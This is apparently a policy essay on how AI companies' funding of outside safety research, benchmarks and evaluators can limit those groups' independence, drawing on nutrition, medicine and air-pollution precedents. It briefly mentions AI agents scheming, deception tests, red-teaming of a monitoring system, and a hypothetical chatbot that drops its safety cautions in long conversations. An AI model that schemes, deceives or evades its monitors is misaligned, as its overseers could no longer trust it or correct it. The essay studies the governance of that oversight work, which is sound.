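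Coca-Cola's 2012 agreement to fund a study of sports drinks in Louisiana shows how these clauses combine. Until the researchers delivered their final report, any publication needed written approval from both parties, although the next sentence said Coca-Cola could only review and comment on the content, not approve it. Coca-Cola could also terminate the agreement early, after which the university had to stop work and "deliver to sponsor all work in progress, including incomplete work". A company that disliked the early results could therefore end the study before the final report and collect the unfinished work, without forbidding anyone to publish.

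Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent the publication of results and did not make funding depend on them. Both statements fit the wording of the agreements, which contain no general veto over publication and no condition about results. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had ended a study because of an unfavourable finding. They object to what the terms would permit, and to the effect on researchers who know this when they write.

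A time limit on delay matters more in AI than in nutrition. In South Carolina, Coca-Cola could hold back a paper for up to 120 days to file a patent or protect its proprietary interests. If Larkfield had the same right and received the dieting paper in month fourteen, it could delay publication until month eighteen, when it plans to start selling to schools. Under the university's 30-day limit, the paper would come out in month fifteen. Larkfield could still stall the paper in slower ways, such as requesting one more analysis that only it can run.

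Researchers can sometimes improve these terms by asking. Coca-Cola's first draft of a grant agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "review and approve (or reject)" anything the university said about the grant. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, called this "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'" and asked Coca-Cola to delete it. After a long email exchange, the company agreed that the two sides would consult each other in good faith. Sievenpiper already had a relationship with Coca-Cola, so a newcomer might have had less success.

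### Confidentiality and data

The South Carolina agreement defined confidential information to include technical or business information about Coca-Cola's products, and allowed the company to remove such information from drafts. Those removals may do little harm to a study of what people eat and how much energy they use, but a chatbot study is about the company's product. The finding that Larkfield's chatbot stops giving cautions in long conversations is arguably technical information about a Larkfield product, so an ordinary confidentiality clause could let Larkfield block its publication.

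The university's draft avoids this by listing what is confidential and excluding findings from that list. But the researchers may need to quote conversations or describe how the unreleased version works to convince readers, and Larkfield could mark that material as confidential. The researchers could then publish their conclusion only without the evidence for it. One remedy is to let a neutral expert decide disputed redactions within a fixed time.

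Data clauses determine what researchers can keep after a termination. Coca-Cola's South Carolina agreement was less restrictive than its Louisiana one. The company could demand the return or destruction only of its own confidential information, so the researchers could keep their own measurements. The equivalent for Larkfield's grant would be to let the group keep its scores and notes even if it had to give back the conversations. Privacy law might require the university to delete teenagers' messages eventually, whatever the agreement says. Losing the conversations would also make the group's findings easier for the company to dismiss, because outsiders couldn't check them.

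### Naming the sponsor

One Coca-Cola agreement allowed the university to credit the company in reports and public releases "if Sponsor so requests, and only if Sponsor requests". Steele and colleagues point out that reputable journals expect authors to name their funders anyway, so the clause probably mattered more for press releases and other publicity.

Readers learn little about a funder's powers from its name alone. Researchers on the South Carolina study described Coca-Cola's money in print as an "unrestricted research grant". Tommy Coggins, who oversaw research contracts at the university, had told a colleague that the studies were not unrestricted and that Coca-Cola had "a substantial say" in how researchers ran them and handled the results. Coggins saw nothing wrong or unusual in this, and noted that nothing barred publication. Steele and colleagues propose that journals require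 authors to attach the funding agreement to their papers. Readers could then see any termination clause, which a funding statement would not normally mention.

### Facebook and the Munich ethics institute

In January 2019 Facebook, now Meta, promised $7.5 million over five years to a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, described the money as an initial grant to an independent research centre, and TUM called it a "financial gift".

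Facebook and TUM kept their contract confidential, but parts of it reached the German press. Facebook had reportedly kept the right to stop paying at any time after the first instalment. If it had planned five equal payments, it had firmly committed only $1.5 million of the $7.5 million it announced. The contract also named Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics, as the institute's director, and TUM needed Facebook's written approval to appoint anyone else.

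Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. He also argued that because the institute would hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not permanent professors, it would have less need to win a second grant and less reason to avoid annoying Facebook.

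His first point is compatible with the reported terms, since a sponsor may leave the choice of topics entirely to a director it has approved and still be free to stop paying. His argument about temporary posts is reasonable for the end of the five years, when the university would have to keep paying any permanent professor. It is weaker for the years before that, because a doctoral student usually needs several years of continuous funding, and the institute would have to find that money elsewhere if Facebook left after the first year. Lütge was looking for other backers, which would have reduced the risk.

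Facebook's control over the choice of director also left room for the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what the contract said. The science ministry answered that it did not have the exact text but, relying on what the university had told it, said that any influence by Facebook was ruled out (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The ministry pointed to the university's codes of conduct for fundraising and research and to a planned independent advisory board, none of which would oblige Facebook to make a second payment.

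The reports describe only what Facebook could do, but they show that a company could announce a five-year commitment, and get publicity for all five years, while binding itself to much less.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

OpenAI hid its funding of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to measure what AI systems can do. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

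Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal OpenAI's funding for its math benchmark until OpenAI announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The mathematicians who worked on the benchmark had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems. According to a post on the online forum LessWrong, they did not know that OpenAI was involved, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. But OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced its score.

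That access mattered because a developer could train a model on the answers. OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. Epoch AI also kept some problems from OpenAI so that it could test models independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test on a reserved set of problems, which it was still developing.

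A written clause would have been an easy improvement: "OpenAI will not use the problems or solutions to train any model, and will let Epoch AI check this." It would still not have fully protected Epoch AI, because an outside group cannot readily inspect a company's training data. The reserved problems were the better protection, since testing a model on them would show whether it had merely learned the answers to the other problems, whatever OpenAI had promised.

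Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the group should have pushed harder to disclose the partnership from the start, especially to the mathematicians. He said future contributors would have clearer information at the outset about who was paying, who could see the data and what they would use it for. Epoch AI has since committed on its *Funders* page to disclosing any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. When it chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

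The page lists OpenAI's payment for the benchmark and two further projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. It gives no amounts for work with companies and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It does give exact sums for charitable donors, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. With that much other money, Epoch AI could probably survive losing OpenAI's business, but readers can't tell how much that business is worth.

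FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to dislike the result. Keeping OpenAI's funding of the benchmark secret still did damage, because for over a month readers treated it as independent when the company with the most to gain from it had paid for it.

### Why a cancelled grant is hard to identify

Neither Munich nor FrontierMath is a case of an AI developer cancelling an outside grant because of a finding. Confirming such a case would require a record of the finding, evidence that the company knew about it, and a document linking the finding to the decision. Apotex supplied all three by writing to Olivieri, but a more careful company could cancel a grant without putting its reason in writing.

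Suppose Larkfield dislikes the dieting study but has signed the university's draft. It pays both instalments, sends no comments, lets the agreement expire in month twenty-four and never offers another grant. It has broken no promise and written no letter that could be leaked. The university's research office sees only a grant that ended on schedule. The lead researcher may suspect the reason but has little to gain by saying so, particularly if other AI companies might fund the next project.

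Even an actual termination can leave almost no public record. Coca-Cola paid the University of South Carolina to develop and evaluate a programme called Active Healthy Living. The contract ended, and a university researcher wrote that the company appeared to have dropped the programme, adding, "I am not sure, because they have not communicated with us in several months". Steele and colleagues found no sign that an unwelcome result was the cause. Outsiders know about this only because a public university had to release its emails. Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover private universities or nonprofit research groups, and officials can withhold or black out parts of what they do release.

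A contract can make non-renewal a little easier to interpret. The university could ask Larkfield to decide by month six whether to fund a second term, before either side knows the study's findings, so that a refusal could not be a reaction to them. Larkfield could reasonably object that it would be committing more money before it could judge the quality of the work. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on renewal criteria at the start and have an outside reviewer apply them, though Larkfield would still choose whether to offer a second term at all.

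### How well contract reform worked in medicine

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tried to change contract terms across medical research by setting conditions for publishing company-sponsored trials. The committee now says authors should avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or limit their ability "to prepare and publish manuscripts independently when and where they choose". Editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish. Companies want their trials in leading journals, so the threat had some force. More than 500 journals were following the rules by late 2002, according to HealthDay (2002).

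The first check was a survey of contracts at 108 US academic medical centres, which Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University ran between November 2001 and January 2002. Duke Health reported that at the typical centre, only 1% of agreements guaranteed that researchers writing up multi-site trials could see all the data. For centres that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%. University lawyers told Schulman's team that they felt "powerless" to change what companies offered. The survey began only about two months after the editors' announcement, so it mostly reflects contracts from before the rule could have had much effect.

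Michelle Mello and two colleagues surveyed medical schools again in 2004, with 107 of the 122 schools they approached taking part, and published the results in 2005. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reports that 93% said they would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results. About 85% would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports that many schools still allowed sponsors to influence publication in other ways, and 17% had been in disputes with companies over access to data.

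Those answers suggest that an outright ban on publishing unfavorable results had become unacceptable at most schools. They can't show how much the editors' rule contributed, because Schulman's team had asked different questions. They also cover only what administrators said they would sign. If stricter schools refused a trial, companies could still take it to the roughly 15% of schools that would accept such control, and industry was paying for about 70% of US drug trials.

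*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or formal plans, of 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could block a paper or at least review it first. Only 39 (9%) left the researchers unconstrained.

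The 86% figure is less damning than it looks. The wording was often so vague that the team had to count vetoes together with simple rights to comment, and the university's draft for Larkfield also allows such comments. Some of the trials began before the editors' rule, and the team did not ask researchers whether companies had used their powers. Trials with constraints were published less often (61% against 72%), but only 39 trials had no constraints, so the gap could easily be chance.

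The evidence on disclosure is stronger. Of the 240 published trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or block papers, 177 (74%) had journal articles that did not mention that right. In 25 articles, the authors' statement suggested they had been free to publish as they wished, but the protocol recorded a restriction in 18 of these cases. Kasenda and colleagues could not see the contracts, so a later agreement may have lifted some restrictions. Still, an editor relying on authors' statements would have been misled in many cases, and the editors' rule depends on such statements unless someone asks for the contract.

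AI researchers have less leverage than medical researchers. An AI developer can reach a large audience through its own website, so it needs a journal's approval less than a drug company does. An AI conference could still adopt the more useful part of the medical reforms by requiring company-funded authors to submit their grant agreements.

Journal editors can't act on studies that are never submitted, so for these medicine relies partly on registration. Researchers are supposed to enter a clinical trial in a public register before it starts, so that there is a record of it even if it stops early. Steele and colleagues want companies to go further and publish complete lists of the studies they have terminated. Under such a rule, Larkfield would have to list the dieting study if it ended the grant in month fifteen, but not if it let the agreement expire in month twenty-four.

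## Funds managed independently of the companies that pay into them

No contract can oblige a company to offer a second grant, so even a university with excellent terms depends on one sponsor's goodwill. An independently managed fund spreads that dependence across the several companies that pay into it. A separate body chooses and supervises the projects. The researchers deal with that body instead of the companies, so a company that dislikes a finding has no agreement with the researchers to end.

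Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot developer, and three rivals each pay $5 million a year into such a fund, which makes 40 grants of $500,000 a year. One grant pays for the study of how Larkfield's chatbot talks to teenagers about dieting. When the group discovers in month fourteen that the chatbot's cautions stop, Larkfield has no termination clause to use. If it refused to pay the next year, the fund would make ten fewer grants, but the dieting study would keep its money, provided the fund had set aside the whole $500,000 at the start. The protection is much weaker if the fund pays for the second year of each study out of the next year's contributions.

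Larkfield still has some influence. The fund's managers know that another study like this one might cost the fund $5 million, so they may choose a less risky one. If the fund covers only, say, the risk of terrorists using AI, the dieting study is ineligible and nobody has to turn it down. Because the fund supplies only money, Larkfield could still close the group's account on the unreleased version.

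A company gains credibility by giving up control. A school has more reason to believe a reassuring study if Larkfield couldn't have stopped it.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI industry's own fund of this kind, the AI Safety Fund, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitments at over $10 million. Part of that came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement did not separate the philanthropists' money from the companies'.

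The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, was to run the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers, and experts from AI companies. The contributors' industry would therefore have a say in the fund but not the final decision.

Meridian gave out the first grants in 2024, to researchers it had approached instead of through an open competition. The grants were for developing ways to test what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models. That limit is understandable, since a fund cannot promise access to unreleased models, but it would have ruled out the Larkfield study and any chance of a warning before launch.

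For its second round, the fund called for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 winners, who had received over $5 million in total. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, won money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming. A University of Toronto project looked at using sanctions to regulate groups of AI agents.

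By then the fund had lost its outside manager. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund itself, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Nothing suggests that the companies wanted this or had any part in Meridian's closure. But the contributors' own industry association now controls the money, and its description of the fund names no outside organisation that selects projects. The Forum credits the second round to "a rigorous review process" without saying who ran it. The founding terms could have prevented this by stating that if the administrator closed, the fund would pass to another body that no contributor controls.

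The Forum plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Based on the published figures, that is probably less than $5 million, so concentrating it makes sense. But under this plan an industry body decides what counts as a bottleneck, which gives companies more say over the research questions than they had under Meridian.

The companies do not seem to have added much since. The Forum described the fund as worth more than $10 million in 2023 and used almost the same words in December 2025. Its founders' spending on AI grew enormously over those two years, so the fund became less important without any company having to cancel a grant.

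### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the larger fund, the Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as their developers intend. The backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic were contributing computing power.

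OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), helping raise the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the projects. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The average comes to about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would fund roughly 12 projects of that size.

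A company that pays into an "independent" fund may still have a say in which projects it supports. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised a final assessment by a panel separate from the staff who had helped the applicants. It also allowed each funder, including companies, to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. It is not public whether Anthropic or AWS did so. OpenAI said its contribution would not change or influence how projects were chosen, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, but that promise did not bind the other funders. A better rule would let companies check proposals for factual mistakes about their models but not score them.

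After selection, the companies have less power. Researchers sign a funding agreement with the project and report to it, and under the published procedure no contributor can end a grant on its own. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have filed reports on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small nonprofit has to pay its staff before the grant money arrives. An interruption of a few months could end research that a university would keep going with its own funds.

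Companies may also have influence through a fund's advisers. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board, is one of the experts who advise on the project's direction. Advisers' ties to grant recipients need managing too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a frequent critic of the leading developers, is another adviser, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. There is no sign that either adviser affected an award, and it would be hard to find experts with no ties at all in such a small field.

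The institute's need for access to AI models also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the contributors, which makes it less independent of them. It advertises to recruits that its staff have priority access to top models, and several of the project's backers are among the companies that build them.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. On its website, *The Alignment Project*, it later said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason there, though it expected to offer other academic grants. According to the notice, the first round awarded over £27 million. That is everything the coalition had announced, so another round would need new contributions. The 60 teams have some security until their grants end, but for now they have no second round to apply to.

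Both AI funds also concentrate on dangerous abilities and on systems that escape control. Neither has a programme for the harms that get companies sued, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. The companies may not have imposed these priorities, since governments and charities helped set them and many researchers share them. But a company could give generously to both funds without ever paying for the research it would least welcome.

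### The National Science Foundation and Amazon

An earlier American programme gave the company less say in choosing projects but left it in control of its own money. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at US universities, each committed $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had just found that Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin, and Amazon was disputing their methods.

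Under the rules for the final round of grants (NSF, 2021), Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of applications and how many got each rating. Winners had to publish their results promptly and release their code under an open licence. Amazon's researchers could advise a team only if the team agreed, and the team could ignore the advice.

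But the two funders paid winning teams separately, NSF through a grant and Amazon through a contract or gift agreement, and each would manage its own award "at its own discretion". If Amazon ended its agreement after a year on a $1 million project split evenly, the team would lose whatever remained of Amazon's $500,000, while NSF's half would continue. This limits the loss, but it still lets a company withdraw its money, which a pooled fund is supposed to prevent. Amazon could also require its own progress reports, meetings and site visits, although NSF told teams not to share anything confidential with it.

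Critics mostly objected to Amazon's involvement in the programme itself. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, told The Seattle Times that Amazon was "piggybacking" on NSF's respected system of peer review. He also pointed out that researchers who wanted to avoid a conflict of interest would have to pass up a federal programme made for their subject. Government Technology's reprint of the article, *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, also quoted Weber's colleague Bill Howe, who welcomed the money as long overdue. Someone planning another audit of Rekognition would have had to either forgo the money or accept Amazon's half along with NSF's.

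Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Nature* that bodies working on fair AI must have public funding. He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers. In a reply that AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) printed in full, NSF stressed that Amazon had no role in selection, that the results would be open and that company researchers could join in only by consent. This answers the worry about biased selection fairly well, but it doesn't address Amazon's control over its half of the payments. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* quoted Weber's simple remedy for that: "Just give money to the National Science Foundation."

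The programme ran for its three planned rounds. It funded 21 projects in the first two, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. In 2022, NSF announced 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million, compared with the $7.6 million it had planned for that round. There appears to be no public case of Amazon ending its half of a grant. The projects in the last round covered subjects such as risk scores in juvenile justice, speech recognition and fair auctions. None of their titles suggests an audit of a named company's product, but NSF had asked for new methods in computer science, so an audit would have been a poor fit regardless of who funded it.

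### The Health Effects Institute

The longest-running example of joint funding is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set it up in 1980 to do research that both would trust, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Historically, the agency provided half of the institute's core funding, and makers of vehicles and engines, 28 of them at one point, provided the other half. A board of directors governs the institute. One committee of outside scientists selects and oversees the studies, and another, which had no part in selecting them, reviews the results.

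The institute's funders want different things. A regulator that sets limits on exhaust fumes wants evidence that will hold up in court, while a vehicle maker wants to know that the limits aren't stricter than the evidence supports. Neither gains much if the other distrusts the institute. By contrast, the four companies that contribute to the AI Safety Fund compete with each other but have much the same interest in avoiding a damaging finding.

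An early federal audit, GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, found that officials at the agency and in the industry both considered the institute's work credible and objective. That assessment was generous, since the institute had completed only four projects by then. It faced a harder test after 1997, when the government based new limits on fine particles largely on two studies that linked the particles to higher death rates. One of them, the Harvard Six Cities study, had followed adults in six American cities for years. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the findings were reliable. The researchers had promised participants privacy, so they could not simply publish the data.

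The institute arranged for independent scientists to reanalyse both studies using the original data, under protections for the participants. In 2000 they confirmed the findings, which strengthened the scientific case for a rule that parts of industry opposed. Vehicle makers, who helped fund the institute, kept paying. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists Ford, General Motors, Toyota and many others as sponsors.

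This is a good precedent for AI, because privacy is one of the main reasons companies give for not releasing conversation records. A trusted body could check a company's study of its users against the raw data and publish only the conclusion. University researchers held the Six Cities data and cooperated, but in AI the records are held by the company that might dislike the answer. An equivalent institute would therefore need a right to see the records as well as the money to analyse them.

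The institute's recent accounts show that its government sponsor can change its support too.

| US dollars, millions (rounded) | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air pollution programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Total income, including other sources | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Spending | 15.2 | 15.7 |
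| Net assets at the end of the year | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The agency paid slightly more in total, but it moved money from the core programme on air pollution to research on energy, mostly oil and gas production. Its grant to the institute had averaged about $5 million a year in 2015–2020. The accounts don't explain the shift, and half of that financial year fell before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, so a political motive is possible but unproven. Industry's contribution held steady at $5.3 million, while the agency gave the core programme $2.2 million, far from an even split. If the institute kept losing money at the latest year's rate, it would use up its net assets in a little over two years.

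Its research may also have less influence, since no funding arrangement can make a government act on research. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reported that internal emails showed the EPA planned to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. A spokeswoman replied that the agency still considered the effects on health. But those benefits would have no dollar value to compare with a rule's costs, however sound the studies behind them.

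### Compulsory payment

A company cannot threaten to cut its next contribution if the law sets the amount. Britain began setting the amount for gambling companies in April 2025. Until then, they had to give something each year to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they chose how much. Most of the money went through charities, mainly GambleAware. Licensed operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. The rates vary by type of gambling to keep the burden proportionate. A company that fails to pay loses its licence, according to the law firm Harris Hagan's *Gambling Commission publishes statutory levy guidance*.

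The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* page reports that the levy raised just under £120 million in a year, more than the £90–100 million forecast. A fifth goes to research, which would be about £24 million.

Researchers welcomed the choice of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, to run research grants. But academics and campaigners criticised its plan for a £10 million gambling research centre, fearing that it would steer scientists towards topics that suit the betting industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy*. The levy stopped companies from setting the budget, and the dispute shifted to who chooses the research questions. Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports a different worry, that government control could politicise research. GambleAware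 lost most of its income to the levy and decided to close by March 2026, so the reform also removed the organisation with the most experience of distributing the money.

An AI levy at the rates gambling companies pay would raise far more than AI companies now give to shared funds. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had annual revenues of about $40 billion and $47 billion. The lowest rate, 0.1%, would raise about $87 million a year from those two companies alone. A fifth of that, $17 million, is probably more than the AI Safety Fund has received in total since 2023. The top rate, 1.1%, would raise about $957 million a year.

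A levy on revenue would miss a developer that gives its models away, but a levy on the compute used for training would not. A company could also move its business to a country without a levy. This matters less if a government charges the levy on sales in its country, wherever the company is based, as gambling regulators already do with foreign betting sites. A government that hopes AI will produce growth may be no more eager than the companies to fund research that could find problems with it, and the American air-pollution case shows that this is a real risk. A levy would therefore still need a selection committee that ministers can't overrule on individual projects.

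### A fixed share of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues proposed a different and much larger commitment in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They urged big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute would have been around $1.7 billion.

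One objection is that the field could not use so much money well. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at its average grant. This partly answers the objection by showing unmet demand among outside researchers, but that demand is far too small to absorb billions. Most of a one-third share would have to be spent on compute and staff inside the companies.

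The proposed third of a company's budget would stay under the company's control, so managers could meet the target and still cancel any particular study. They could also meet it by relabelling other work as safety research, as the looser wording of OpenAI's later 20% compute pledge would allow. A share is still worth having because, unlike a fixed sum such as the AI Safety Fund's, it grows with the company. Requiring companies to pay part of it to an outside body would also protect individual studies. If OpenAI had paid a tenth of that third to such a body in 2024, the body would have received about $170 million, roughly five times the Alignment Project's first round, and nobody at OpenAI could have stopped a project the body funded.

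## Evaluators that refuse or cap company money

An independent fund can pay researchers, but it can't give them access to unreleased models. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety practices, have to get that access from the companies they are judging. Several have adopted written rules that limit what else they will accept from those companies.

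### What the rules allow

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced agents. It has taken no money from AI companies. According to METR, its income comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models) make or direct. METR was previously open to gifts from these employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. In *Why donate?*, METR explains that it relies on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy.

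METR does accept free use of the companies' models ("significant free tokens"). Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for use. METR uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would slow all of this work.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and proposes policy, has refused corporate funding since mid-2022. This rule is easier for AI Now to keep than for model evaluators, because policy research seldom requires access to a company's unreleased models.

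*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the lab's six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce refused payment from OpenAI for the review, both for itself and for its staff, but OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace.

Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, limits its income from for-profit developers to 10% of its total annual revenue. It charges them market rates where practical, and promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from this consulting. It keeps the right to publish anything that isn't confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. But it signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't discuss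 its tests of unreleased models.

The cap covers charities "acting on behalf of" developers, but it is unclear which charities that includes. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies partly financed, among the main supporters. FAR.AI could reasonably count the fund's grant towards the cap or treat it as ordinary philanthropy.

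Epoch AI charges companies at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid inadvertently subsidising them. Besides OpenAI, it has worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and its published policy sets no percentage limit on income from companies. Epoch AI also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. The hedge is sensible, but it gives Epoch AI a small stake in the industry it measures.

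Apollo Research has moved furthest towards the market. In January 2026 it left its charitable sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and it is seeking its first customers among the leading companies developing or using such agents. Some of these customers may therefore be companies whose models it also tests. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance.

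To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats, and a future sixth seat, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff. He can put the mission before profit, but the other two directors can outvote him. Apollo's commercial interests could also bias its findings in either direction, because a harsh report might lose a customer, while evidence that AI agents deceive people might increase sales of its monitoring tools.

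### Whether an evaluator should charge

METR's rule responds to the danger that an evaluator will try to please a company that pays for its tests, because the company can hire someone else next time. Company-funded drug studies report favourable results more often than other studies, which offers some support for this concern, but they are a poor guide to an evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from companies and designs its own tests.

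FAR.AI and Epoch AI worry instead that if an evaluator works for free, charitable donors pay for a service that a very rich company needs and could easily afford.

The cost to donors can be small. In October 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. At $500,000 per person per year, the middle of the 2023 range for safety staff, those six person-weeks would cost about $58,000, not counting preparation and writing. Even several times that amount would be a very small expense for OpenAI.

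Skilled people are scarcer than money. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A fee would not quickly produce another researcher. The main help OpenAI received was three weeks of work by two specialists, who would have been unavailable for other work even if OpenAI had paid. Charging might still discourage companies from requesting work they don't much need.

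Whether the subsidy is objectionable depends on who receives the results. METR published a report on the weaknesses it found, so outsiders learned something about OpenAI's safeguards. When FAR.AI tests an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement, the client may be the only one to learn anything, and in that case charging the full price is fairer to the donors. An evaluator could refuse payment for public assessments and charge for private advice. It would need to keep the two separate, because a company that buys a lot of private advice could threaten to stop buying it after a bad public report.

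A ban on company money is also more practical for some evaluators than others. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A new group without well-known researchers might have to choose between company contracts and closing.

### What a 10% cap leaves out

Suppose an evaluator has annual revenue of $20 million and, like FAR.AI, caps company money at 10%. Companies can pay it at most $2 million, and donors supply the other $18 million. It employs 40 people at an average cost of $500,000. It also gets free tokens worth $3 million at the companies' normal prices, and one developer lets it test a model before release.

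| What happens | Effect on the accounts | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| All company clients leave | Loses $2 million | The evaluator may have to cut 4 of its 40 jobs |
| Companies end free tokens | Must find $3 million to replace them | The evaluator can buy use of released models but has to cut something else |
| The developer closes its unreleased model | No change | The test before release stops |
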